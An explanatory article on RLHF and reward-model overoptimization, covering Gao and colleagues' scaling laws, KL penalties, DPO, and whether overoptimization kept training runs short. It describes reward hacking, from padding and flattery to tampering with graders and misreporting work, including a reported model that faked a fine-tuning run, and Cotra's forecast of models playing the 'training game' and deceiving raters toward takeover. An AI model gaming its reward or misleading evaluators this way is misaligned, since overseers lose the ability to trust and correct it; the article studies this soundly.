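# Did exploitable reward models limit RLHF, and is that why its reward hacking stayed mild?

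## How human preferences become a training reward, and the two places it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on narrow language tasks such as summarizing text. InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made RLHF the standard method for training general assistants.

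People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer that a model produces in training, so RLHF uses a second neural network, called a reward model, to score them instead. The reward model learns from a sample of human judgements which answers people prefer, and its score serves as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that with harder training against a fixed reward model, the score keeps rising, but the quality it is meant to measure rises at first and then falls. Models trained with RLHF have mostly cheated in small ways, by padding their answers or flattering the user, and one possible reason is that this limit forced developers to stop training before anything worse could develop.

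### From comparisons to a score

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. They first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the starting version of the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. A policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

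OpenAI then asked the raters to rank answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between six and 36 pairs per prompt. Comparing two answers is often much easier than composing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

A ranking is not yet a reward. To get from one to the other, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

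$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the answer that wins the comparison and *y_l* the one that loses. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding five points to every score would not change the probabilities. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

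To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into groups, trained reward models on some groups and tested them on others. The reward models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for raters whose comparisons they had learned from and 69.6% of the time for other raters. The raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. So on ordinary answers, a reward model predicted a rater's choice almost as well as another rater would, but training moves the language model beyond ordinary answers.

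### Training against the score

In the last step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in any one update. The quantity it tries to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

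The 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts *x* and over the answers *y* that the policy π gives to them. The first term, *r(x, y)*, is the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the answer is under the current policy with how likely it was under the starting one, π_start, and β sets the price of moving away. With β at 0.1, say, an answer that training has made ten times likelier loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points. (The main InstructGPT models also had a term that rewarded continued skill at predicting ordinary text, because RLHF alone had worsened their results on some standard language tests.)

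The average of the logarithm in that formula over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far a trained policy has moved from its start. Suppose the starting model answers a question briefly half the time and at length half the time, and the trained model gives the long answer 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is much larger when training makes a rare answer common. If the trained model always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in a hundred times, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

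Developers add the penalty because they do not trust the reward model on every output. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift away from the fine-tuned model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat divergence from the fine-tuned model as a budget, beyond which performance can level off or fall.

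Best-of-n sampling puts the same kind of pressure on a reward model without training anything. The policy writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.3, −0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, best-of-4 returns the third. The divergence from the starting policy is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.64 nats for best-of-4. It grows slowly, reaching about 6 nats at 1,000 samples and about 10 at 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. They warn against using divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n for a similar amount of progress.

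### Reward-model error and rater error

Reward-model error is the difference between the reward model's score and the judgement a rater would give. Rater error is the difference between that judgement and the quality the developer wants.

Suppose a user asks how long savings take to double at 3% annual interest. With compounding, the answer is about 23 and a half years, but the policy confidently answers 33 and shows tidy working. Suppose also that a rater would do the sum, notice the mistake and prefer a clumsier answer that gets it right. If the reward model still scores the confident answer higher, because confident answers with tidy working usually won in its training data, that is a reward-model error. If OpenAI showed this pair to the rater and retrained the reward model on the result, the wrong answer's score would fall relative to the correct one's.

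Now suppose a rater does not do the sum. A hundred divided by three is about 33 and the answer reads well, so the rater prefers it. The reward model predicts this preference correctly, but the answer is still wrong. More comparisons from the same rater would only train the reward model to give such answers high scores more reliably. This rater error calls for a different remedy, such as more time, better tools or more expert raters.

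Both failures look the same from outside because a wrong answer gets a high reward. Gao and colleagues distinguish them and say that their experiments capture only the mismatch between the reward model and the labels it learned from. They illustrate the mismatch between labels and human intent with earlier work in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models trained against written marking criteria. The grader may mark criteria as met when stronger graders disagree, or the criteria themselves may favour answers that judges who don't use them consider worse.

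Even careful raters can make errors. Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters had not written the prompts and could misread what a user wanted. When labeling training data, the raters also put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what OpenAI really cared about. Some of the gap between the labels and the goal therefore came from the instructions.

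### Mild and severe reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly in a way the developer did not intend. Either kind of error can make this possible. The argument about RLHF depends on how bad the resulting behaviour is, and a rough test is enough to judge that.

A hack is mild if the flaw is in the answer itself, where a reader who looks for it can find it. Examples include padding, showy formatting, flattery, unearned confidence and the savings answer, which anyone with a calculator can refute. A hack is severe if the model tampers with whatever grades it or misrepresents the work it has done. If the policy had also falsely claimed to have checked the 33 years against a bank's records, the hack would be severe, even though the figure would be no more wrong.

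Reward hacking can be frequent but mild, as when a model pads nine answers in ten, or rare but severe, as when a model rewrites a failing test once in ten thousand tasks. The claim that reward hacking stayed mild under RLHF is about severity, so even a very high rate of flattery would not refute it.

### Cotra's forecast and the puzzle

RLHF is no longer the only large source of reward. Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, developers have also trained models at scale against verifiers, which are automatic checks such as an answer key for a math problem or unit tests for a program. The RLHF Book's chapter *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling* describes this as a small change to the machinery, in which a function that returns a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise replaces the reward model. Training practice changed more, because models can train on the same problems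 hundreds or thousands of times, and many developers dropped the KL penalty, partly because they considered the new reward less prone to overoptimization. A verifier is still a proxy, since a program can pass its tests and be wrong.

Before that shift, the best-known warning about severe hacking was about human feedback, in Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra imagines a company that trains a single very capable model on a wide range of tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgement. Because human judgement has systematic errors, deceit will get more reward than honesty on some tasks, and a model that understands people and its own training well enough will find those tasks. It will "play the training game", behaving as well as possible wherever its evaluators can tell and misleading them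 where that gets more reward. Her examples for the training phase range from telling people what they want to hear, which is mild on the test above, to persuading them that it did a better job than it had, which is severe. The takeover comes later, once many copies of the model work in the outside world and people can no longer follow what they do.

Cotra's forecast assumed that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this way of training scales far enough to automate frontier research, and that companies take only basic and obvious precautions against takeover. Given all three, she thought takeover more likely than not, though she was not confident even of this conditional claim. To play the training game, a model must also plan creatively and understand its own situation well, and she writes in an appendix that the models of 2022 had too little of either ability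 to do so. Honest-looking chatbots in 2022 or 2023 therefore do not count against the forecast. Good visible behaviour in general does not count against it either, because Cotra expected ordinary safety training to remove whatever misbehaviour developers could see and test for.

The forecast is also less specific to RLHF than people often assume. Cotra's recipe mixes human judgement with automated signals, such as whether code compiles. In a footnote she agrees that including human feedback is better than relying on automated rewards alone, though she considers the default version of human feedback highly dangerous too. She thought outright tampering, such as editing the logs that evaluators see or the scores they enter, was more speculative than playing on their biases, because people would find tampering more alarming and punish it harder if they discovered it, and because the opportunities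 might be rare. She firmly predicted that models would exploit rater error, but reward-model error plays almost no part in her argument.

The severe cases of reward hacking collected since then come mostly from models trained heavily against verifiers, which would surprise anyone who expected human feedback to be the main source of trouble. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an online survey of such cases, reports that nearly all of its examples involve models with extensive reinforcement learning, including one that faked a fine-tuning run after failing to speed it up. Its author suspects that this training causes the hacking, but the pattern alone cannot establish that.

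One explanation for why RLHF produced so little deception of human raters is that the training runs were too short. A reward model has many easily exploited flaws, such as a preference for long answers, and a policy will tend to find these well before it finds an elaborate way to deceive a person. Once it exploits them, the answers get visibly worse and the developer stops training. On this account, the raters were never seriously tested, but they would have been if the reward model could have withstood more training.

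The rival explanation is that people are harder to fool than automatic checks. A unit test records a pass even if the program cheated, but a rater who notices a rigged test or an invented result can mark it down, and the reward model will learn to do the same. If this is right, longer RLHF runs would have produced more polished answers and perhaps more flattery, but not much tampering or false reporting.

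These explanations imply different outcomes when developers collect fresh comparisons or build more robust reward models, and so can train for longer before overoptimization sets in. If reward hacking stayed mild because training runs were short, it should become more severe as runs get longer. If it stayed mild because of the raters, its severity should depend on how much they can see and check. The historical comparison between RLHF and training against verifiers can't show which explanation is right by itself, because the models trained against verifiers were also more capable and often had access to files and tests that a chatbot answering a question did not.

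## How gold-reward experiments locate the point where more optimization hurts

To find the overoptimization limit, a researcher has to stop training at many points and measure the real quality of the answers at each one. This is expensive with human raters, because it takes many comparisons to estimate how often they prefer one version of a policy to another, the differences are often small, and a curve needs many such estimates. Gao and colleagues write that researchers had often seen overoptimization before 2022, but that the cost of human labels had kept them from measuring it carefully. They avoided that cost by running their experiment without human raters.

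### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues started with the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They then ran the whole RLHF procedure with the gold model as the rater. A policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer counted as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they set aside 10% for testing.

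They trained new reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000. They dropped two smaller ones that did little better than chance. In the main experiments, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-n. Only the proxy's score guided the optimization, but the researchers could easily look up the gold score of any answer.

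They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that the answers score one standard deviation above the starting policy's average gold score.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer best-of-n picked with a small proxy of 12 million parameters as the number of samples grew.

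| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n always keeps the answer with the highest proxy score, so that score never falls as more answers are sampled. The gold score on a single question can change erratically. With ten samples the system picks the right answer, but with 30 it picks a worse one that has a higher proxy score. Averaged over many questions, the gold reward rises and then falls smoothly.

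### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly linearly.

Two formulas fit the gold curves, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

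In both formulas, *a* determines the early gain and *b* how strongly the curve bends back down. Their values depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on, so they differ between the two formulas.

The limit sits where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, which puts the peak at *d* = *a*/2*b*, with a gold reward of *a*²/4*b*. Gold reward is back to zero, meaning no better than the starting policy, at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*. Setting it to zero gives log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, and therefore

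$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

Here gold reward returns to zero when log *d* = *a*/*b*, which is *e* times the peak distance, or about 2.7 times.

For example, if *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, then *a*/*b* is 3 and the peak is at *e*², or about 7.4. These values do not come from the experiments.

| Point in training | *d* | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
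| Half the peak distance | 3.7 | 14 | 1.25 |
| Peak | 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| Twice the peak distance | 14.8 | 218 | 0.91 |
| Back to the starting level | 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

As the first row shows, a run that stops at half the peak distance already has 85% of the gold reward available at the peak, whatever *a* and *b* are. A developer who keeps training runs short therefore gives up little. Going too far does more harm, but the damage is gradual. At twice the peak distance, the policy still has 61% of the best gain, and its answers are still better on average than before RLHF.

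Best-of-n behaves differently because its KL grows slowly with the number of samples. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, to take illustrative values, gold reward peaks at *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. It would fall back to zero at 25 nats, which takes roughly 200 billion samples. Best-of-n would therefore become too expensive to continue long before it did as much harm as a careless reinforcement learning run could.

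Of the two formulas, the one for best-of-n was tested on new data. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to 1,000 samples. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and it predicted the new results well.

The formula for reinforcement learning has less evidence behind it. When fitted to the early part of the runs, it extended to the later part, but its form was chosen by trying several on data already collected. It also can't be right for very short runs, because its slope is infinite at the start. Replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*) fixed this but made predictions at larger distances substantially worse. The peak and the region around it are therefore better established than either end of the curve.

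They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It kept rising roughly linearly with *d*, so a developer who watched only this score would see nothing wrong.

The KL at which overoptimization begins depends on the method, so neither formula gives a safe number of nats for RLHF in general. KL counts every change in the policy's outputs, including rewording that doesn't affect the reward, and some small changes can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

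### What moves the peak

If the limit on optimization kept RLHF's reward hacking mild, it matters whether that limit changed as models grew. Gao and colleagues varied the reward model's size and data, the policy's size and the KL penalty.

Policies could be optimized further against larger reward models before the gold reward began to fall. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted reward models of every size, while *b* fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Because the peak distance depends exponentially on *a*/*b*, a modest fall in *b* moves the peak much further out. In the illustrative example, lowering *b* from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and doubles the gold reward there, from 1.5 to 3. The example shows why a somewhat better reward model could allow a much longer run, though its numbers are not a forecast for a real model.

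With the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters, training on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although *a* and *b* did not change as neatly with data as they did with size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, and larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past this threshold. Training longer on the same comparisons did not help because it added no information about which answers are better. Four passes over the same data did not improve gold reward, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

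Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand the same amount of optimization, whether they reached that error through model size or through data. They found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, a developer could estimate before starting how far to train.

Policy size had little effect on the point where more optimization began to hurt. The researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy to check whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's flaws faster. If it did, the limit would tighten with every new generation of models. The larger policy started from a better level and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which measures how much the policy exploits the proxy, was also almost the same.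 The larger policy didn't reach the peak in fewer steps, since it had moved less far from its start after the same number of steps. The result was similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters.

If this holds, a company that enlarged its policy and reward model together should have been able to optimize further before it hurt performance, because the larger reward model would help and the larger policy would do no harm. But the evidence on policy size is weak, since it comes from only two policy sizes, one five times the other. Gao and colleagues say that their look at policy size was brief and could have missed a trend.

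Surprisingly, they found that the KL penalty, the standard protection against overoptimization, had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. When they trained with penalties of different strengths, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, but gold reward at any given distance was no higher than without a penalty. If this is generally true, a developer can use the penalty to choose how far along the curve to go, but not to raise the curve.

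The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, widening the gap between proxy and gold reward. One possible reason is that a run with a penalty takes many more steps to cover the same distance, and the policy may find more of the proxy's flaws in those extra steps. This could not happen if the proxy were nearly perfect, because a higher proxy reward would also mean a higher gold reward.

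The RLHF Book, which summarizes research on overoptimization for practitioners, describes the penalty differently. It says a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues warn that their own result may depend heavily on the training settings, so the equivalence with early stopping is best treated as a finding about their setup. They set the penalty to zero for the rest of their experiments. They also report that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

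### Why gold reward falls instead of levelling off

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but it explains little about why. Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to distinguish several ways a measure can fail, two of which correspond to the two constants in the formulas.

Regressional Goodhart is what happens when the proxy equals the truth plus random noise. Whoever picks the answers with the highest scores picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. When both follow a normal distribution, the share of the proxy's gain that is real is

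$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If quality has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, quality accounts for 80% of the proxy's variance, so an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1.6 points above average in true quality. More selection still brings more quality. Noise of this kind can make the gold curve less steep than the proxy curve, but it cannot make the gold curve turn down. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and *a* as a measure of this noise.

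The researchers attribute most of the *b* term to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the policy toward answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. When the policy then writes answers three times as long as any in the training data, the extra length no longer makes them better, but the score keeps rising. In other experiments with the InstructGPT prompts, the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. They interpret the decline of the *b* term in larger reward models as a gain in robustness.

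In a third kind, causal Goodhart, the reward model favors a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. For example, length may go with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. Padding an answer without adding information then raises the reward but leaves quality unchanged. In these experiments, this would look much like random noise.

New comparisons on the policy's latest answers train the reward model on kinds of answers it hasn't seen, so they should help with the extremal part. On this basis, Gao and colleagues derive a formula for refreshing the reward model repeatedly, in which the benefit comes entirely through *b* and any loss captured by *a* remains.

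This explanation is still an interpretation, because the researchers did not separately measure how much of the decline came from unfamiliar answers. They argue that extremal Goodhart can produce a decline and simple noise cannot, but they acknowledge that noise with a less convenient distribution could too.

### Whether the curve holds with other judges

These results rely on a neural network as a stand-in for human judges. In 2020, before InstructGPT, OpenAI researchers had run the experiment with human judges, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained several policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the starting policy and others moved far from it. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked them less than the reward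 model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

These human ratings are the most direct evidence that the decline is real and doesn't happen only between two reward models. They don't test the formulas, though. Each point on such a curve needs its own round of human comparisons, which is why Gao and colleagues used a synthetic rater. The raters also judged one fairly narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts, which gives a model less room to go wrong than open-ended conversation does.

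Anthropic researchers tried a cheaper check in 2022, which the RLHF Book describes. They split a set of preference comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against only one of them. At first both scores rose. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. A developer can run this check without hiring anyone, but it is likely to miss some overoptimization. Two reward models trained on similar comparisons may share a weakness, such as scoring long answers too highly, and a policy that exploits it will score well on both.

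The same worry applies to the gold model. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may be substantially correlated, which could keep their results from carrying over to the real world. Their proxies and gold model were all built on GPT-3. The synthetic labels were also cleaner than human ones, since the gold model always picked the answer with the higher score, while the InstructGPT raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Both factors probably made the proxies look more robust to optimization than they would have been with people. But most of the proxies were far smaller than InstructGPT's reward model, which would make them look less robust. The net effect is unclear, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for any particular limit in nats.

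A judge from a different family of models removes part of this worry. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4 to judge summaries by models from the Pythia family, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They were studying methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rests on a piece of algebra. The RLHF objective, with its KL penalty, has an exact solution in which the reward of an answer can be read off from how much likelier the trained policy makes it:

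$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels out. It then trains the policy, which in effect acts as its own reward model, to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to the raters' choices.

DPO still overoptimizes. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. As they let the policy move further from its starting point, the share of its summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the ones in the dataset rose and then fell. With loose constraints, the best results often came after training on a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse.

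Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in *d*, which is the form of their best-of-n formula, did about as well. So the results support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't show which of the two formulas describes it better. The win rates may also reflect preferences particular to GPT-4 rather than those of people.

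A policy can overoptimize even when nobody is scoring its new answers. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, where one rater preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody rated C. The training objective requires only that the policy treat A and B alike, so the policy can split its probability between them or give nearly all of it to C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so many answers are as unconstrained as C. In a toy version of the problem, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

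Their result on model size appears to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that larger and smaller policies peaked at the same point. The smallest Pythia model moved furthest from its starting point and began to get worse almost at once, while the largest held up better and showed little or no decline under IPO. But in DPO the policy and the reward model are the same network, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The Pythia result may therefore be another case of larger reward models withstanding more optimization. The experiment can't separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size, because doing so requires two networks.

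A correction that discourages long answers changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, so length was not the only flaw that the policies exploited. Among models of one size, how accurately the policy's implied reward picked the preferred answer had no visible relation to the quality of its summaries. This casts doubt on whether a test on held-out comparisons can tell a developer how far to train. It does not refute Gao and colleagues' suspicion, since they looked at separate reward models, but their evidence was already weak.

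### What the gold model leaves out

The gold reward is correct by definition, which removes rater error from the experiment. In the riddle about the holes, the gold model scored "a sponge" at 0.48 and the pothole at 0.55. A person who knows the riddle would call the pothole answer wrong, but in the experiment it counts as the better answer. If a policy had learned to write false answers that the gold model scored highly, the researchers would have recorded an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

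The experiments show that reward-model error can end useful training and that a better reward model delays this. They don't show whether a policy would learn to mislead human raters if a better reward model let it train for longer, because they included no human raters.

They also do not cover a policy that deliberately works against its reward model, which Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this because they considered their models too weak to carry out such a strategy. The policies they observed drifted into answers that the proxy overrated, without any plan to exploit it. Gao and colleagues thought it entirely plausible that later systems would become capable of such a strategy. They warned that the formulas might then break down, possibly through a sudden change that smooth curves fitted to weaker models would not predict.

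## Whether overoptimization is what kept RLHF runs short

Many people who train language models assume that overoptimization keeps RLHF short. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this claim in August 2024, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2024). Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and wrote that developers can't run RLHF for too long because the language model quickly learns to exploit the reward model. Open-ended tasks such as writing jokes, summarizing and answering ambiguous questions have no objective result to use as the reward, unlike games, where winning can be the reward. He thought this was why nobody had yet convincingly trained a language model on real rewards across such tasks.

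Karpathy complains that the reward tracks what looks good to people instead of what is correct, which is rater error, and that the policy exploits the reward model, which is reward-model error. Only the second problem is supposed to force a run to stop early.

In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert describes a run that seems healthy to a developer because the training reward keeps climbing, even though scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline. He argues in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the book, that RLHF can never fully escape this problem because its reward is a learned model of preferences. The chapter illustrates the pattern with a curve that he labels a sketch of a recurring kind of plot.

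Both men know the field well, but neither gives a number of steps or explains why a particular run ended. The overoptimization limit explains a run's length only if more training would soon have lowered quality and the developer stopped for that reason. A run could also be short because the developer ran out of money or patience. If something other than overoptimization ended the runs, better reward models alone would not have lengthened them.

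### What the developers reported

Three papers give enough detail to check whether overoptimization kept runs short. The first is the InstructGPT paper. The second, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), describes an early assistant built at Anthropic. The third, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model of that name and an experimental forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

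The table lists the training settings each paper reports. An episode, or sample, is one answer that the policy writes and the reward model or verifier scores. A step is one round of training on a batch of answers.

| Run | Length | KL | Stopping rule | Stated reason for the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 256,000 episodes, or 500 steps of 512 | Penalty weight 0.02; divergence not stated | Fixed number of episodes | Not stated |
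| Anthropic's assistant | Not stated | Penalty weight 0.001; divergence typically under 100 | Not stated, but some unstable runs ended early | Larger models trained longer because their training was "more robust" |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, verifiers only | 10,400 steps of 512, or 5.3 million answers | Penalty weight 0.001, with the reference model replaced every 400 steps; divergence not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
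| DeepSeek-R1, second reinforcement learning stage | 1,700 steps, with preference rewards only in the last 400 | Most settings carried over from the first stage, where the weight was 0.001 | Preference rewards limited to 400 steps | More steps "may lead to reward hacking" |

Only DeepSeek says that it kept preference training short because of reward hacking.

If DeepSeek kept its batch size of 512 in the second stage, the policy generated about 205,000 answers while preference rewards were in use, and the reward models scored only some of them. That total is close to InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes. But the two companies used different algorithms, policies and reward models three years apart, so the similarity is weak evidence for a common limit.

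The KL penalty can't explain why Anthropic's runs were short. Its weight was only 0.001, so a policy that had moved 100 nats from its start would lose 0.1 points of reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.1 points raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty had very little effect during most of training and might be unnecessary.

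For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters for 256,000 episodes each. The episodes used about 31,000 different prompts, so each policy answered each prompt roughly eight times. In the appendix describing the training procedure, they give no reason for stopping there.

One of their design choices suggests that they were still some way from the limit. They scored all three policies with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, although a 175-billion-parameter one might have predicted preferences better. The larger model was less stable in training, and using it for reinforcement learning would have taken much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models also led to equally strong policies.

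Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimization, so a better reward model should have made a visible difference if the policies had been close to the limit. Far from the limit, the larger and smaller reward models would give similar results. This inference is tentative because the experiments were preliminary and the larger reward model's instability could have cancelled out its advantage. Still, InstructGPT's published settings show that the run was short but don't show that overoptimization was the reason.

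### Anthropic's split-data test

The split-data test gives more direct evidence about Anthropic's assistant. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on half of their comparisons and another on the other half, then trained policies against the first and scored them with the second. They used seven sizes of policy, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. To make the scores of two reward models comparable, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on the same held-out data.

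The two scores eventually diverged in every run, after about 150,000 samples in the highlighted run. Larger reward models were more robust. The 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave low scores to policies trained against smaller ones.

The first reward model began to overstate the policy's progress at 150,000 samples. This is not the overoptimization limit, which is the point where quality peaks. The second score can keep rising after 150,000 samples, but more slowly. In the experiments with a gold reward model, the proxy reward also overstated the gains before the gold reward peaked.

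Two features of the setup also affect the number. Each reward model was trained on only half of the comparisons, and the scores would probably have separated later with one trained on all of them. Anthropic also cut answers off at 32 tokens in this test, or roughly two dozen words, compared with 128 tokens in its other runs. That left little room for padding, which is one of the easiest ways to exploit a reward model, so the scores might have separated sooner with longer answers. Comparing the 150,000 samples with InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes therefore doesn't show that OpenAI trained too long.

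Anthropic did not use the number as a stopping rule either. The test continued to at least 200,000 samples, and the researchers had assembled about 506,000 prompts for training the assistant, most of them written by a language model. They don't say how many samples the final assistant trained on.

The researchers do comment on training length in an appendix on gender bias. Bias scores seemed to grow with model size, and they suspected the reason was that they had trained the larger models for longer, "because their training is more robust". Elsewhere in the paper, robustness usually means that a reward model's score keeps agreeing with people's judgments as training goes on. If it means that here, overoptimization did influence how long Anthropic trained. But the researchers also found small models harder to keep stable, and they may have meant only that.

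They also had people compare versions of the assistant saved at different points in training. Raters held conversations in which two versions each offered a reply, and chose the reply they preferred. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. By this measure, the assistant improved significantly over training, though less than the reward model had predicted.

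Part of the shortfall came from a difference between the training and test conversations, not from the policy exploiting its reward model. During training, the policy added a single reply to a conversation that other models had written. In the test, the versions being compared wrote every reply. When the researchers ran the reward model on the raters' actual conversations, its scores were well below those it had given in training, and this drop accounted for a large share of the shortfall. When human ratings fall behind the reward, the cause may therefore be a change in the conversations as well as overoptimization.

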